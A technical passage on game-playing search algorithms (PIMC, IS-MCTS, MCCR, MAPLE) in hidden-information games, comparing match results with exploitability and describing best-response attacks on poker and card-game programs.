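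The program chooses its move in s1 independently of its move in s2. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, PIMC counts how often the sampled first player picked heads and plays the opposite of the majority. With 100 samples, heads and tails tie about 8% of the time. If the program breaks ties by playing heads, it plays heads 54% of the time in both states and loses an average of 0.08 per match to a first player who always picks heads. Replacing the samples with an exact calculation makes this worse, because if heads and tails get equal weight, every search ends in a tie, so the program always plays heads and can lose every match.

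PIMC also gives the opponent information that the real opponent lacks. In an example from Arjonilla and colleagues, a player can leave with a payoff of −0.6 or make a hidden choice in rock, paper, scissors. Playing on is worth 0, but PIMC values it at −1 because it lets the opponent counter every choice perfectly. A player using PIMC therefore leaves.

### Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search

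The second method, Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search (IS-MCTS), builds one tree for all the hidden positions. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, presented it as an adaptation of the search used in Go programs. Lisý (2014), in *Alternative Selection Functions for Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gives the steps of one iteration during a match:

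1. The program picks one of the hidden situations that fit what it has seen, each with equal probability.
2. It plays forward from there, choosing actions for both players. All the situations that a player can't tell apart share one set of statistics, which reduces strategy fusion.
3. When it reaches an information state for the first time, it adds the state to the tree and plays the rest of the game at random.
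4. It updates the average result and the number of visits for each action it chose from the tree.

Step 2 usually chooses actions by a rule called UCT, which takes the action with the highest value of x + C√(2 ln n / m), where x is the action's average result so far, m is the number of times the program has tried it, n is the number of visits to the information state, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions the program has tried less often. At the end of the search, the program plays the action it has tried most. Other versions replace UCT with regret matching or with Exp3, which chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their estimated total reward.

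Unlike Online Outcome Sampling, IS-MCTS never samples hands that can no longer occur. In Kuhn poker, an opener holding the Jack therefore searches only deals with that card. The simulated responder learns from those deals that calling a bet always wins, so the opener never bluffs. If the opener instead holds the Queen, checks and faces a bet, the new search gives the responder's Jack and King equal weight. Calling then averages 0 while folding loses 1, so the opener always calls. PIMC makes the same choices.

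By the formula given earlier, an opener who plays the Jack and Queen this way can guarantee only −3/18 of a chip per hand, however they play the King, compared with −1/18 at equilibrium. Each search finds good play against an opponent who effectively knows the opener's card, but bluffing is profitable only because the responder can't tell a bet with the Jack from a bet with the King.

### The 2019 matches

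Šustr and colleagues played their 2019 program, Monte Carlo continual resolving (MCCR), against IS-MCTS. The programs had 0.3 seconds to prepare and 0.1 seconds per move in the smaller games, and 5 seconds to prepare and 1 second per move in the larger ones. Each pair of programs played thousands of matches and swapped sides. The table gives MCCR's average result as a percentage of the largest payoff in the game for two versions, one that starts each search from scratch and one that keeps its data between searches.

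| Game | Fresh MCCR against UCT | Fresh MCCR against regret matching | MCCR with kept data against UCT | MCCR with kept data against regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | −8.1 | −5.5 | −6.5 | −2.8 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | −56.0 | −35.6 | −69.1 | −56.4 |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | +5.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| Liar's Dice, two dice each | −44.8 | −39.8 | −33.4 | −33.6 |
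| Small poker game | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Larger poker game | −2.5 | −3.0 | −6.9 | −4.1 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | −14.3 | −20.9 | −6.2 | −6.9 |

IS-MCTS won in every game except the smallest version of Liar's Dice, where its regret-matching version still beat the fresh MCCR. If a win in Goofspiel is worth 1 and a loss −1, MCCR's result of −56% means it scored about 22%, counting draws as half a win.

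MCCR's guarantee didn't help because it ensures low exploitability only after enough samples. A player's exploitability is at least the amount an opponent wins from it above the value of the game. Goofspiel's value is 0 for both players, so the fresh MCCR's losses at one second per move show that it was exploitable for at least 56% of the largest payoff. The matches therefore compared an unsound program with one that was sound in theory but still far from equilibrium.

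Lisý and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2015 with Online Outcome Sampling. In six-card Goofspiel at 0.1 seconds per move, it scored about 50% against both the UCT and regret-matching versions of IS-MCTS. Lisý and colleagues call its failure to exploit their mistakes a common disadvantage of equilibrium play. In 13-card Goofspiel at one second per move, it scored only about 30% against the UCT version.

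### Why winning doesn't measure exploitability

A match can show that a program is exploitable but can't rule it out. Lisý had IS-MCTS programs play each other in six-card Goofspiel, where neither side has an advantage. At 0.1 seconds per move, the UCT version scored 62.9% against itself when it moved first, but only 25.5% against the Exp3 version when it moved second. Its play as second mover was therefore exploitable for at least 0.49 per match, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. This weakness would not have been apparent from its matches against random opponents, most of which it won.

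Exp3 did best in these matches, scoring about 57% against regret matching. But when Lisý ran the programs for longer from the start of the game and computed exact best replies, Exp3 approached equilibrium more slowly. After 500 seconds, its distance from equilibrium was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for regret matching. Lisý concludes that other opponents would probably do much better against Exp3 than those in the tournament did.

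Rankings can also change between experiments. In 13-card Goofspiel at one second per move, regret matching scored about 56% against UCT in Lisý's 2014 tests. In the 2019 tests, which also allowed five seconds of preparation, UCT scored about 61% against regret matching. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit those opponents' particular flaws.

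### Exact best replies

*StratFormer* (2026) uses Leduc poker because the game is small enough for a computer to find exact best replies. It computes an equilibrium with a million iterations of CFR, which brings the exploitability below 10^−6. Exploitability figures are not always comparable across papers, since *StratFormer* halves the sum of the two players' exploitabilities while Lisý reports the whole sum.

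By Lisý's measure, the UCT version of IS-MCTS eventually got worse with more search time. In six-card Goofspiel, it was closest to equilibrium after 25 seconds, at a distance of 0.39. In a simplified phantom tic-tac-toe, it was closest after about 10 seconds, at 0.27. The regret matching version kept improving, but no version got within 0.1 of equilibrium after 30 minutes and about 100 million iterations.

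Those runs all started from the beginning of the game. Lisý and colleagues also tested programs that search again at every move, using an approximate method that merges the results of 500 matches. In Goofspiel, both the UCT and the regret-matching versions became more exploitable as the time per move rose from 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. In Liar's Dice, they hardly improved after 0.4 seconds. In the small poker game, IS-MCTS was less exploitable than Online Outcome Sampling with its default settings. Lisý and colleagues suggest that when time is short, running more iterations to avoid bad moves matters more than concealing which cards one holds.

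These figures understate how exploitable the UCT version is in actual play. In matches it plays its most-visited action, but Lisý and colleagues measured a strategy that chooses each action with probability proportional to its visit count. They explain that always playing the most-visited action would often be as exploitable as possible in these games.

IS-MCTS is also exploitable in poker. *Student of Games* ran a separate IS-MCTS search at every information state, combined the results into one strategy, and tried many settings. The best resulting strategy could still be exploited for 465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This figure includes every kind of error, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from inconsistencies between searches.

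### Two studies from 2026

Legends of Code and Magic is a card game designed for AI competitions. Each player builds a 30-card deck and then plays a battle with it. At the start of the battle, the opponent's hidden cards have about 2^101 possibilities, too many for a search that lists them. ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, uses a trained network and no search.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) adds a form of PIMC to a network that imitates the competition's runner-up. The program builds complete plans for its turn, keeping the 24 most promising as it goes. It samples up to 384 possible sets of hidden cards, plays out one reply by the opponent for each plan, and chooses the plan with the best average evaluation. This takes at most 185 milliseconds.

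The program won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.37% to 52.33%. Without search, the same network won only 26.8%. Rubin calls the result certified, meaning the games ran under the official referee and the 200-millisecond limit, with the settings, seeds and number of games fixed in advance. The certification applies to the win rate, not exploitability. The games covered only the battle, with identical decks that ByteRL chose for both sides. The program couldn't have entered the competition because it used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory and the limit was 256 megabytes.

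MAPLE combines the two unsound methods. It samples five hidden positions, as PIMC does, but uses all of them in a single tree, as IS-MCTS does. At each new point in the tree, a neural network evaluates every sampled position that is still possible there, and MAPLE averages the results. A second network picks the five positions from 50 candidates by estimating which best fit the player's observations.

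Li and colleagues compared MAPLE, which searches positions in a shared tree, with AlphaZe**, an earlier program that searches each position separately. MAPLE's Elo rating was 291 points higher in 9×9 Phantom Go, a form of Go with hidden stones, and 136 points higher in 11×11 Dark Hex. Against the same opponents, MAPLE scored 88% in Phantom Go and 82% in Dark Hex, compared with 59% and 68% for AlphaZe**. Sharing a tree did not always help, since MAPLE was 54 Elo points weaker than AlphaZe** in Dark Hex when its positions were chosen at random.

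The opponents were two saved versions of each of the three programs in the comparison. None had trained to exploit MAPLE, and Li and colleagues didn't measure exploitability. The ratings are good evidence that MAPLE plays better than AlphaZe**, but they can't show whether an informed opponent could beat it easily.

### Attacks on programs that are too large to solve

In large games, a tester can't compute the best reply to a program but can build an attacker that looks for a good one. The standard attack in poker, local best response (Lisý and Bowling, 2017), beat older poker programs by several big blinds per hand but lost to DeepStack. The attacker can look up how the program would play every hand, and it uses this to update the program's range after each action. It then chooses among folding, calling and a few bet sizes by estimating how often the program will fold and assuming that nobody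 bets again.

In Kuhn poker, this method gives the responder an exact best reply, because the responder acts only once. In hold'em, it misses plans that need several bets, so its winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability. It is also much slower against a program that searches separately for each hand, because the attacker has to repeat the search for every hand the program could hold, whereas one DeepStack search covers them all.

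In other games, a tester can train the attacker. Rubin repeated an attack that earlier researchers had used on ByteRL. The attacker, a neural network, trains for 250 rounds against a program that doesn't change. The table shows the attacker's average win rate over its last five evaluations and its best result.

| Program under attack | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's best win rate |
|---|---|---|
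| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 samples | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 samples | 69.3% | 74.5% |

ByteRL, the competition's champion, lost nine games in ten to an opponent that had trained against it, while the unsound searches did much better. Unsound search can therefore be better than a weak strategy without search, even against an informed opponent.

But search may not explain the whole difference, because Rubin trained only one attacker per program and the searching programs used different networks from ByteRL. The searching programs also knew the opponent's deck and used far fewer samples than the certified version. Rubin did not measure the certified version's exploitability but thinks it is probably higher. An attacker may also fail because the program is hard to learn against, for example because its random samples make its play noisy.

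### When the risk matters

An opponent who learns only from results needs many matches to detect a weakness. Suppose a program plays (0.6, 0.6) in Coordinated Matching Pennies, which loses an average of 0.2 per match to a first player who always picks heads. Each result is 1 or −1, so it takes about 100 matches for an average gain of 0.2 to reach twice its standard error. A gain of 0.02 would take about 10,000 matches. In the top-ranked player's 20 games against Obscuro, the gain would have had to average about 0.45 per game to reach that threshold.

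An opponent with a copy of the program can run it privately as often as they like, as Rubin's attacker did, and arrive at the first real match with a counter-strategy ready. A program that anyone can download, or that plays thousands of matches without changing, is therefore much riskier than one that plays a single tournament. The opponents in the 2019 table did not test this risk because none of them adapted to the program they were playing.

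A copy of the program is most useful to an opponent who can predict its random seeds. If a PIMC program reuses a seed whenever it reaches a given state, it always gives the same answer there. An opponent with a copy can check before the match whether the program gives the same answer in s1 and s2 and, if it does, win every time.

The game also matters, because some games need little balance between states. If heads paid the second player 3 extra in Coordinated Matching Pennies, it would be the best choice in both states whatever the first player did, and separate searches would always agree. Long and colleagues found that PIMC's success depends on features of the game such as how quickly play reveals the hidden information and how often the last choice decides the winner.

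Rubin measured similar features in Legends of Code and Magic. The number of possible hidden hands shrank quickly as players used their cards, and two sampled worlds usually had the same winner when played to the end. Rubin suggests that a single hidden card seldom decides the game, so an unsound search has fewer chances to go wrong. In Kuhn poker, one hidden card decides every hand that reaches a showdown, and the same kind of search makes an opener lose three times as much as necessary.
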